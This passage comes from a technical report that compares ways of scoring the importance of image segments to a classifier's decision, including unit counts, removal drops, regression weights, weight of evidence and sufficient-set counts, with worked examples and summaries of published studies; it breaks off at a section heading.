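If the changes below the threshold are negligible, a segment's removal drop equals its unit count times the average contribution (w_u × Δ_ui) of the units counted. This is 1 × 3 = 3 for A, 1 × 2 = 2 for B and 4 × 0.75 = 3 for C. A and C have equal drops because C affects four times as many units as A, but each contributes a quarter as much on average.

The rankings must agree if these averages are the same for all segments and the segments do not interact. This is guaranteed, for example, if each unit responds to a single segment, all units have the same positive weight, and all changes are the same size. The removal drop and the regression weight are then each a fixed multiple of the count.

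The scores can agree even when segments are not independent. Suppose that every unit has the same positive weight and needs the same number of segments, k, and that it is active only if all k are visible. A segment's count is then the number of units that need it. The removal drop is this count times the weight, and the regression score with uniform masks is the removal drop divided by 2^(k−1), so all three rankings are the same.

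The rankings can differ when k varies across units. If segment P belongs to two units that need three segments each, and Q activates one unit alone, P leads Q by 2 to 1 in both the count and the removal drop. With uniform masks, P's regression weight is 1/2 and Q's is 1. How closely trained networks meet any of these conditions has to be measured.

### Copies of a unit and implementation invariance

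A more basic objection to counting is that the number of units can change while the network computes the same function. If we replace h1 in the example with six identical copies, each with a weight of 1/2 instead of 3, they still contribute 3 in total when A is visible. The class score for every mask stays the same, and therefore so do all removal drops and regression weights. But A's count rises from 1 to 6, which moves it from a tie for last place to first, ahead of C's 4.

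Conversely, a single unit with a weight of 1 can replace h3, h4 and h5, which reduces C's count from 4 to 2. Rescaling can also change a count, without adding or removing any units. If h1's activation shrinks to a tenth and its weight grows from 3 to 30, the output is unchanged, but h1 falls below the threshold of 0.5 and is no longer counted. Basing each unit's threshold on the usual spread of its activations would fix the rescaling problem but not the duplication problem.

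The count lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. This axiom requires an attribution method to give identical scores for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that have the same output for every input. They argue that a network may have more adjustable weights than it needs to represent a function, so training can arrive at different weights for the same function depending on where it started. They consider it undesirable for the explanation to differ as a result.

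They illustrate the problem with two small networks:

first network = max(max(x₁, 0) − 1 − max(x₂, 0), 0)

second network = max(max(x₁ − 1, 0) − max(x₂, 0), 0)

The expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. Integrated gradients assign 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks, while DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. A count can also differ, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output of the unit that responds to x₁ by 3 in the first network and by 2 in the second. A threshold of 2.5 therefore counts the unit only in the first network.

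Other papers make the same point about different scores. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies it to a method that measures interactions from a network's first layer, since equivalent networks can have very different first layers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that scores that can differ between equivalent networks may carry information about the architecture.

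The removal drop and regression weights pass this test automatically because they use only the model's outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that LIME passes, but object that LIME may sample only a region where the output is flat and so miss an input that matters. This happens in the example network when the kernel is very narrow, and A and B then get no credit for h2.

A defender of counting can reply that the count describes the internal computation, which can differ between networks with the same outputs. If one of the six copies of h1 failed, the network's score would fall by 0.5, whereas a failure of the original h1 would lower it by 3. An importance score based only on the intact network's outputs cannot detect this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their work does not address the logic a network uses.

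In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) offer some support for looking inside the network. They argue that an explanation should consist of quantities that the network computes before its prediction and combines directly to produce it. Otherwise, the explanation may be only a rationalisation. They criticise LIME and SHAP because importance can be divided among correlated inputs in several ways. This problem is small for image LIME, which hides each segment independently of the others.

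But the products of weights and activations meet their standard better than a count of units does, because the network adds up the products to get the class score and doesn't use the count. They also point out that the features in the last layer are hard to interpret. They instead propose a network that computes a coefficient for every pixel, multiplies it by the pixel's value, and adds up the results, so that anyone can read off each region's contribution. The coefficients still depend on the whole picture, so hiding one region can change the contributions of the others.

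The reply supports using the count to measure spread, but not to rank importance, even within a single network. Training doesn't necessarily make the number of copies of a feature proportional to its effect, so A may outrank C only because the network has more copies of A's detectors.

### Why log-odds are more likely to add up than probabilities

Regression summarises each segment with a single number, which works best when the effects of the segments add up. Probability theory gives a reason to expect this more of log-odds than of probabilities. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950 onwards, is the change in the log-odds when new evidence arrives:

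weight of evidence = log(odds with the evidence) − log(odds without it) = log(probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / its probability if the hypothesis is false)

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu. The fever's weight of evidence is log 2, however common flu is. For a picture with hidden segments, the log-odds with everything hidden serve as the starting log-odds, and each revealed segment adds or subtracts evidence.

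The weight of two pieces of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. According to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Good proved that weight of evidence is, up to a constant factor, the only measure with this additivity and a few other desirable properties. If the two pieces are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, their separate weights can be added without adjusting the second for the first. *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) gives this as the condition for independent evidence.

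Equal steps in log-odds or in a class score can change the probability by different amounts. If the probability of "dog" starts at 50 per cent and two independent segments each multiply the odds by 9, the first raises the probability to 90 per cent and the second raises it to 98.8 per cent.

Probabilities can also create interactions that are absent from the class score. Suppose the rival class in the example network has a fixed score of 5. When B is hidden, A adds 5 to the class score whether or not C is visible, but it raises the probability by 49 percentage points when C is hidden and by 71 when C is visible. Fitting the regression to probabilities with uniform masks gives A, B and C weights of 0.53, 0.19 and 0.29, so B and C no longer tie as they did when the regression used the class score.

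The difference between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the classes' probabilities. When there are only two classes, this difference is the log-odds. A single class score is not a log-odds, because adding 10 to every class score changes no probability. To explain why a network chose "dog" over "tennis ball", one can therefore subtract the regression weights for "tennis ball" from those for "dog", which gives the weights for the log of the ratio of the two probabilities.

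Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, found that the choice between class scores and final probabilities matters for similar classes. For a picture of elephants, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of evidence for their class scores looked alike, but the maps based on the final probabilities differed, with the ears as the crucial feature that separated the classes. A class score measures only the support for one class, whereas the log-odds also include the support for the other classes.

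Their method, prediction difference analysis, measures the importance of a patch as

log₂(odds of the class with the full picture) − log₂(odds of the class with the patch removed)

A value of 1 means that removing the patch halves the odds. The method replaces each patch of 10 by 10 pixels with ten samples from a statistical model of what would fit its surroundings, rather than one fixed fill, and averages the resulting probabilities. A pixel's score is the average over all patches that contain it. In a picture of a cockatoo, the face supported the classification, while parts of the body counted against it, probably because they also fitted the second choice, "white wolf".

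For hidden units, Zintgraf and colleagues use the difference in activation, the change Δ_ui averaged over several fills. For class probabilities, they use the drop in log-odds when a patch is removed, which is the weight of evidence of that patch given the rest of the picture. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead add groups of pixels in a fixed order and condition each group on those before it. Their weights always add up to the total, but each weight depends on the order. In the example network, the order A, B, C gives A 5 points, B 0 and C 3, while the reverse order gives A 3, B 4 and C 1. Averaging the weights over all orders gives the Shapley values of the log-odds.

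Segments can still depend on each other when evidence is measured in log-odds. If one half of a dog's face is visible, the other half is largely predictable and adds little new evidence. This affects scores computed with Zintgraf and colleagues' realistic fills, where a patch scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. An easily predicted segment can therefore get a low score even if the network relies on it heavily.

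Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) use weight of evidence to measure something quite different in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*. They run LIME or SHAP many times and test the hypothesis that a certain set of features is the important one. They take the share of runs that select exactly this set as its probability after the evidence. They prove that if the set comes from the method's own average scores, its weight of evidence goes to infinity as the variation between runs disappears. A unit count, which gives the same ranking every time, would therefore get an infinite weight of evidence even if the ranking were wrong. If the set comes from outside knowledge, the same calculation tests agreement with that knowledge.

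### Hidden units as sources of evidence

In *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Denœux (2018) applies a related idea to individual hidden units. Dempster-Shafer theory allows part of a belief to be uncommitted, so it can represent ignorance differently from evenly balanced evidence. A piece of evidence that supports a class to degree s leaves a share of 1 − s uncommitted, and its weight is −ln(1 − s). When two independent pieces support the same class, Dempster's rule multiplies their uncommitted shares, so their weights add.

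For two classes, Denœux assigns each unit in the last hidden layer the weight

w_j = output weight × activation + α_j

where the constants α_j divide the network's overall constant among the units. A positive w_j is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence for its rival. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the totals on the two sides, Dempster's rule and a standard conversion to probabilities give

probability of the class = 1 / (1 + e^(w⁻ − w⁺))

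This is exactly the probability that the network computes. It depends only on the difference between w⁺ and w⁻, so it cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from a conflict between strong pieces of evidence:

| w⁺ | w⁻ | Belief in the class | Belief in the rival | Uncommitted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

If the constants α_j are zero, the full picture in the example network has supporting evidence of 9 and opposing evidence of 1. Hiding C removes 4 of the support and all of the opposition. The removal drop is the difference, 3, while the total evidence removed is 5. This total is the sum of the products' absolute values, the intermediate step between the removal drop and the count. A unit count also adds support and opposition together, but it gives every unit the same weight. The six copies of h1 also leave the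 Dempster-Shafer total unchanged, because together they supply 6 × 1/2 = 3.

The division into support and opposition is not unique, because many choices of the constants α_j give the same probabilities. Denœux chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared weights over the training data. In effect, each unit then supplies evidence according to how far its activation is above or below its average, so an inactive unit can be evidence too. In one of his examples, which predicts heart attacks from age and cholesterol, an age above about 50 supports the diagnosis and a lower age counts against it. The removal drop does not depend on these constants, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

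Dempster's rule also assumes that the units are independent sources. Six copies of h1 are not independent, but the formula still reproduces the network's probability because the rule only adds up the weights. The match therefore does not show that hidden units in trained networks carry independent evidence. Denœux's experiments were also small, with two input variables and at most ten units in the last hidden layer.

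### Reasons vectors

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, combine units by addition as well, but they judge a unit by when it is active rather than by its output weight. They run the network on a sample of labelled pictures and list the unit's activation on each one. This list is the unit's reasons vector. To find how strongly it supports a label, they start with equal probabilities for all the pictures, multiply each by e raised to the unit's activation, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The strength is

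strength = 1/2 × log(odds of the label after the update / odds before it)

which is half the weight of evidence. For a group of units, they add the vectors and apply the same formula.

Although the vectors of units add, the strength of a group of units is generally not the sum of their separate strengths. For example, if two of four pictures show dogs, and a unit has an activation of 2 on the first dog and 0 on the other three pictures, its strength for "dog" is 0.72. Adding a second unit with the same activations gives the pair a strength of 1.66, which is more than the sum of their separate strengths, 1.43. If the second unit instead has its activation of 2 on the other dog, the pair has a strength of only 1.00. A count of units that support "dog" would be 2 in both cases.

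Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the strengths on LeNet, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. They took the 20 units in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network then chose a different digit for every picture except some of the 1s. Steering it towards a particular wrong digit is harder, and this worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. The strengths therefore contain information about what the units do, although such large changes can push a network well outside its normal range.

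A reasons vector describes a unit across many pictures, so it does not score the segments of any one picture. When adding up the changes that a segment causes, the output weights are a safer choice than the strengths for explaining a particular class score, because the network uses the output weights to calculate that score. A unit can be active on pictures of dogs without contributing to the "dog" score, and Leino and colleagues' comparison of influence with average activation suggests that activity and contribution can differ greatly. Combined reasons vectors also lack implementation invariance, because six copies of h1 multiply its part of the combined vector by six even if smaller output weights keep the class score the same.

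## How trained image networks combine evidence from several regions

The drop in class score when a segment is removed agrees with the segment's regression weight if each segment adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is visible. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, nearly meets this condition for regions that are far apart. Deeper convolutional networks depart from it more, and some vision transformers depend heavily on how distant parts of the picture fit together.

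### Networks that add up evidence from patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, networks designed to add up evidence from small image patches. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit in the top layer responds to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It computes 2,048 features for each patch, turns them into evidence for every class with a weighted sum, and averages the evidence over all patches to get the class scores. It ignores where the patches are, so five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

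A BagNet with 33-pixel patches ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches it did so for 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. Adding up the evidence from separate patches is therefore enough to classify most of these photographs. In a BagNet, the effect of hiding two segments exactly equals the sum of their separate effects if the segments are more than a patch width apart. Neighbouring segments can interact, because some patches overlap both.

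To find out how nearly ordinary networks do the same, Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into a grid of squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the picture. They filled the selected squares with their mean colour, first one at a time and then all together, and compared

drop in the class score with all selected squares hidden

with

sum of the drops with each selected square hidden alone

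The second quantity is a sum of removal drops, so the comparison directly tests whether removal drops add up. In VGG-16 the two quantities correlated closely once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, but the correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks. The result supports both the removal drop and the regression weight as summaries of distant regions in VGG-16, and counts against both in the deeper networks. But correlation is a lenient test, because it would still be perfect if hiding all the squares together always produced half the sum of the separate drops.

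The parts of a picture that mattered to BagNets also mattered to ordinary networks. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 patches that the 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest for the class. Each patch was 8 by 8 pixels, and together they covered about 13 per cent of the picture. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Hiding patches chosen by DeepLIFT, which had access to the internals of the tested network, lowered it to 0.16, 0.38 and 0.48 in the same three networks.

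In a further experiment, Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence for a class with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that the class score became a count of supporting patches. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original. This supports counting the regions that favour a class, but it gives little support to a unit count, because the threshold applies to evidence that the network has already weighted towards the class. These findings all concern networks available in 2019.

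### Sufficient sets and their parts

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, approached the question from the opposite direction and asked how little of a picture a network needs. Their procedure, sub-explanation counting, has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into 49 patches, 7 by 7, and use a strongly blurred copy of the picture as the fill.
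2. Search for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90 per cent of the full picture's class probability. The search follows only the five most promising combinations at each step.
3. Delete patches from each set one at a time, and stop when the probability falls below half of its value for the full picture.
4. Count the smaller sets that remain above a chosen level, such as 50 per cent. These are the sub-explanations.

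A network is compositional if its confidence declines gradually as patches disappear from a sufficient set, which produces many sub-explanations. It is disjunctive if it has several small sufficient sets, any of which will do, but quickly loses confidence when a set loses a patch. Jiang and colleagues ran the procedure on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and 13 networks, including these:

| Network | Type | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Sub-explanations at 50% or more |
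|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | same design, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | modern convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
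| LeViT-256 | transformer taught by a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt are compositional, while the other convolutional networks and the distilled transformers are more disjunctive. Larger sets have more subsets, which inflates the sub-explanation counts for transformers. But set size cannot explain the whole difference, because ConvNeXt-T has smaller sufficient sets than VGG19 yet 16 times as many sub-explanations.

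Jiang and colleagues then changed one design element at a time. Shrinking the area that each layer covers reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40 per cent in both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Changing the normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, had a larger effect. Both networks normally use layer normalisation, which rescales all channels together. Switching the versions with smaller areas to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, cut the counts by another 78 per cent, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. The average set size barely changed in ConvNeXt, so it does not distort that comparison. Group normalisation, which rescales channels in groups, kept the counts above 7,000. Accuracy varied by less than two percentage points.

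This may be because, in networks with batch normalisation, a few channels in the last block had much larger activations than the rest. If those channels dominate the prediction, counting units misrepresents it.

The results depend on the fill. With grey instead of blur, Swin-T's count of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T still had the most sub-explanations of the networks tested this way, but it had 6 times as many as ResNet50 instead of 24 times as many. Its sufficient sets also became smaller than ResNet50's, so the finding that transformers need more patches does not hold for every fill.

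Sub-explanation counting also uses probabilities, and this makes it a poor test of whether class scores add up. Suppose that a picture has six equal regions, that the log-odds of the class are −5 with everything hidden, and that each region adds a fixed amount:

| Log-odds added per region | Regions needed for 90% of the full probability | Minimal sufficient sets | Different sub-explanations at 50% or more |
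|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

The first network looks disjunctive and the second compositional, although both simply add evidence. A regression on the log-odds would fit both exactly. In the first network, removing any one region would barely lower the probability, because the remaining five are more than enough to keep it high. Jiang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against hiding regions one at a time and measuring the change in probability, especially for disjunctive networks, but they do not show whether the class scores are additive. The results cover networks from 2022 and earlier.

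### Segments that each suffice on their own

In the most extreme disjunctive case, the picture contains several segments that are each enough on their own. Philosophers call this causal overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window at once and either alone would have broken it. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) used a method called CLEAR Image to search for it in chest X-rays.

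The method first makes a contrast image, a version of the X-ray that belongs to the other class. White and colleagues studied pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce a healthy version of each diseased X-ray. They used the generated content only inside the lungs. Regions where the two versions differ strongly become the first segments. The algorithm then adds segments from the remaining area, based on texture and brightness, because the differences alone missed regions that mattered to the classifier.

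The contrast image also serves as the fill. CLEAR Image replaces every combination of one to four segments with the healthy version, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = constant + sum of (coefficient × mask entry)

Here a mask entry of 1 stands for the original segment and 0 for the healthy version. The fit gives extra weight to combinations that change the classification. Users can add products of mask entries to represent interactions. The method also measures how far the formula's predictions are from the classifier's output.

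In one X-ray, the classifier's probability of disease was 1. Replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone left it unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43, close to the formula's prediction of 0.44. Each segment's removal drop, measured in probability, is therefore zero, even though the classification depends on the two together. Replacing a single segment changed the classification in only 17 per cent of the X-rays. Another 30 per cent required replacing two segments, 24 per cent three and 24 per cent four, and in the rest even four were not enough.

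CLEAR Image detects overdetermination by looking for segments that would each raise the probability above 99 per cent if every other segment were healthy. In another X-ray, the constant was −4.9 and the coefficient of segment 9 was 11.7, so this segment alone gave L = 6.8 and a probability of 99.9 per cent. Segment 11 alone was also enough to exceed 99 per cent. White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17 per cent of the X-rays.

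The 17 per cent is a rough estimate because it comes from the formula, not from running the classifier on each segment alone. The formula was fitted to pictures with at most four segments replaced. Testing whether one segment is sufficient means replacing all the others, which is at least ten in an X-ray with 11 or more segments.

White and colleagues argue that LIME and KernelSHAP cannot represent overdetermination. If two segments each raise the probability from about 0 to about 1, a linear formula that fits each one alone predicts about 2 for both together. The objection is correct for probabilities, but CLEAR Image's own formula is linear in the log-odds unless the user adds product terms, so overdetermination is compatible with additive evidence. Overdetermination distorts regression weights fitted to probabilities much more than weights fitted to log-odds.

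They also tested the method on artificial pictures in which "disease" requires a square and either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. In an example with all three shapes, the fitted formula correctly required the square and at least one of the other two for the diagnosis.

White and colleagues selected 2,440 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and used about 80 per cent of them to train two convolutional classifiers, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. They report that CLEAR Image outperformed methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME by an average of 27 per cent on 95 X-rays in which a hospital doctor had marked the diseased regions, and by an average of 31 per cent on 100 artificial pictures.

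These figures come from a pointing game, which divides the image into 49 squares and checks them in order of importance until every marked region has been found. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. It measures agreement with the doctor, but a classifier may rely on something else. CLEAR Image also had a contrast image and a lung outline to guide its segments, while LIME used quickshift, so the 27 per cent does not show that the regression formula is better than LIME's. Like the estimate of overdetermination, the figure concerns two convolutional designs that were already several years old in 2023.

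### Interactions among ten regions

More recent work measures the interactions themselves. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, describe a network's output as a sum of two kinds of terms. An AND term contributes a fixed amount when all the regions in a set are visible, and an OR term when at least one of them is. The example network from earlier in the report needs four such terms:

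class score = 3A + C + 2 × (A or B) + 2 × (B and C)

Zhang and colleagues took one picture from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested VGG-16 and three ResNets. They divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks and chose the ten with the highest average activation. They then ran the network on all 1,024 combinations of these blocks, replacing the omitted blocks with a fixed set of values, and recorded the log-odds of the correct class. They searched for the set of effects with the smallest total size that matched every output within a small tolerance.

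Ten regions allow about 2,000 terms, but few had a noticeable effect. The study also included language models and a classifier of 3D shapes, and across all the models the average number of strong terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs with an R-squared of 0.997.

A linear formula for ten regions has only ten coefficients, so the result does not show that these networks are nearly additive. It supports regressions that add a small selection of products, as PolySHAP and OddSHAP do, more than it supports LIME's formula. It is also evidence against the removal drop, which does not capture OR terms. The search favours short descriptions by design. The other 15 blocks stayed visible throughout, so the experiment did not test how the ten regions interact with the rest of the picture.

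Interactions among many regions appear less dependable than the effects of single regions. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of a set of small pictures and compared their terms. More than 70 per cent of the total effect of single regions appeared in both networks, compared with about 33 per cent for terms with six regions. During training, terms with many regions first weakened, then grew again as the network began to overfit, or learn details peculiar to its training pictures. A linear surrogate may therefore fit an overfitted network less well.

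Zhang and colleagues also argue that the network as a whole, rather than particular neurons, encodes these interactions. If so, a count of changed neurons can show that a segment affected many of them without showing which combinations of segments matter.

### Distant parts in vision transformers

Attempts to estimate Shapley values provide some evidence about how vision transformers combine patches. If a network simply added the effects of its patches, KernelSHAP's linear formula would be exact and extra terms could not improve it. In the *PolySHAP* experiments, which included transformers with 9 and 16 patches, Fumagalli and colleagues found that adding products of two and three mask entries to the formula made the estimates more accurate. The patches therefore interact, but the lower error does not show how large these interactions are compared with the effects of single patches.

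Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested whether networks use the arrangement of parts. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network passes only if it names both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. Results for four of the 86 models show how little ordinary accuracy reveals about this ability:

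| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures and captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet one identifies more than three times as many pairs as the other. The difference therefore depends heavily on training, and knowing that a network is a vision transformer is not enough to predict how it combines evidence.

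A high score rules out the BagNet rule, which ignores position, but does not by itself rule out additive evidence, because a network could give each piece a fixed value that depends on its position. Doshi and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time, so that each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this greatly reduced the number of pairs named correctly, while allowing only more distant exchanges had little or no effect. The transformer trained on labelled pictures depended less on distant exchanges.

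In a network like DINOv2, a region's contribution therefore probably depends on regions far away. This weakens the assumption that a segment has the same effect in every context. Without that assumption, the removal drop describes the segment's effect only in the full picture. A regression weight is still a valid average, but it hides more of the variation. A unit count has the same limitation as the removal drop.

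Long-range exchange of information also makes it harder to read evidence from individual patches. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examined whether patch features in the last layer agree with the prediction, as they generally do in convolutional classifiers. Most but not all transformer classifiers showed this agreement, and models trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, tended towards the reverse. Adding up evidence patch by patch, which is exact in a BagNet, can therefore point to the wrong regions in a transformer, and counts of local features are less reliable for the same reason.

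## Counting changed decisions and sufficient sets of segments

The scores above measure how far an output moves or how many hidden units change. Other methods record only whether the network still assigns the original class to a masked picture, and they count masks or sets of segments by that outcome. They don't need class scores, so they also work on a program that outputs only its top class. In the example network, a masked picture keeps the original class if its score is at least 5, and five of the eight masks meet this condition.

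### Fault localisation in DeepCover

Programmers use statistical fault localisation to find bugs. They run a program on many tests, record which statements each test executes, and rank the statements by how often they appear in failing and passing tests. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, apply this to pictures with a tool called DeepCover. Each test is a copy of the picture with some pixels replaced by a background colour. It passes if the network keeps the original label and fails if the network loses it. A visible pixel takes the place of an executed statement, and each pixel gets four counts:

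- a_ep, the masks with the pixel shown and the label kept
- a_ef, the masks with the pixel shown and the label lost
- a_np, the masks with the pixel hidden and the label kept
- a_nf, the masks with the pixel hidden and the label lost

DeepCover turns the counts into a score with one of four formulas from software testing:

Ochiai = a_ef / √((a_ef + a_nf) × (a_ef + a_ep))

Tarantula = F / (F + P), where F = a_ef / (a_ef + a_nf) and P = a_ep / (a_ep + a_np)

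Zoltar = a_ef / (a_ef + a_nf + a_ep + 10,000 × a_nf × a_ep / a_ef)

Wong-II = a_ef − a_ep

The method works for segments in the same way. Over all eight masks of the example network, the counts are:

| Segment | Shown, kept | Shown, lost | Hidden, kept | Hidden, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All four formulas favour elements that appear often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. That suits a bug, which causes failures, but a visible dog's face causes the network to keep its label. With the definitions as printed, A therefore comes last, because the network never loses the label while A is visible. If kept and lost trade places, A comes first:

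| Formula | A, as printed | B and C, as printed | A, swapped | B and C, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Tarantula | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Zoltar | 0 (in the limit) | 0.00002 | 0.80 | 0.00045 |
| Wong-II | −4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The printed definitions are probably a mistake, because DeepCover needs the important pixels at the top of its ranking. It adds pixels to a blank picture, starting from the top, until the network assigns the original class. In the example, the swapped ranking stops after adding A, while the printed ranking stops only after adding both B and C. The resulting set of pixels always keeps the class, but it may include a pixel that later additions made unnecessary.

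The choice among the four formulas matters less for pictures than for software. If every pixel is visible in the same number of masks, a pixel's "shown, kept" count determines its other three counts, because the total numbers of kept and lost masks are the same for all pixels. All four swapped formulas rise with that count, so they rank the pixels the same way. Statements in a program run in very different numbers of tests, so the formulas can disagree there. DeepCover hides pixels at random, so disagreements between its formulas come from chance differences in how often each pixel was visible.

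DeepCover adjusts the number of pixels it hides as it goes. The first mask hides a fifth of the picture. Each time the network keeps the label, the next mask hides a further sixth of the picture, and each time the label changes, the next mask hides a sixth less. Most of the 2,000 masks therefore hide close to the amount at which the classification changes, and the numbers of kept and lost labels are similar. LIME's masks, by contrast, hide about half of the segments even if nearly all of the masks make the network lose the label.

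### Decision counts as regression weights

The same counts also give a regression weight. Let the output be 1 if the network keeps the label and 0 if it loses it, and fit LIME's linear formula to all 2^d masks, with equal weights and no ridge penalty. As with class scores, each weight is the average output with the segment shown minus the average with it hidden. Half of the masks show segment j and half hide it, so

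β_j = (kept masks with j shown − kept masks with j hidden) / 2^(d−1)

Each mask that shows segment j can be paired with the mask that differs only in hiding j. There are 2^(d−1) such pairs, one for each context, which is a choice of which other segments to show. A pair adds 1 to the numerator if the network keeps the label only when j is shown, subtracts 1 if it keeps the label only when j is hidden, and adds 0 if j makes no difference. If showing j never makes the network lose the label, nothing is subtracted, and the regression weight equals the share of contexts in which j is pivotal.

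In the example, A is pivotal unless B and C are both visible, so its weight is 3/4. B is pivotal only when C is visible and A is hidden, so its weight is 1/4, and C's weight is also 1/4. Counting and regression are the same calculation here. A's weight is three times that of B or C when we use yes-or-no decisions, but only twice when we use class scores, which gave weights of 4, 2 and 2. The linear formula fits the decisions less well than it fits the scores, with an R-squared of 0.73 instead of 0.92.

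Marichal and Mathonet report in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) that Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman proved in general that unweighted least squares returns the Banzhaf value. In *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012), Marichal and Mathonet add that the result still holds when the formula includes only some of the variables, so leaving a few segments out of the regression does not change the weights of the rest.

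The regression weight differs from a plain count of changed decisions if showing a segment sometimes removes the label, for example because the segment contains a competing object. If showing a segment produces the label in 30 per cent of contexts and removes it in another 30 per cent, the segment is pivotal in 60 per cent of contexts, but its regression weight is zero.

The share also depends on how many segments the masks hide. Marichal and Mathonet's 2010 paper covers masks that show each segment independently with a probability other than one half. If that probability is p for every segment in the example, A's weight is 1 − p² and the weights of B and C are each p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, the setting Re Depaolini and Hasson used, A's weight is 0.51 and the other two are 0.21. As p approaches 1, all three weights fall to zero, because hiding any single segment of the full picture leaves the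 class unchanged.

That last case is the removal drop applied to decisions. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, call the equivalent score for training examples the leave-one-out value. It is especially uninformative for decisions, because every segment scores zero when the network is confident about the full picture.

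### Thresholds and lost margins

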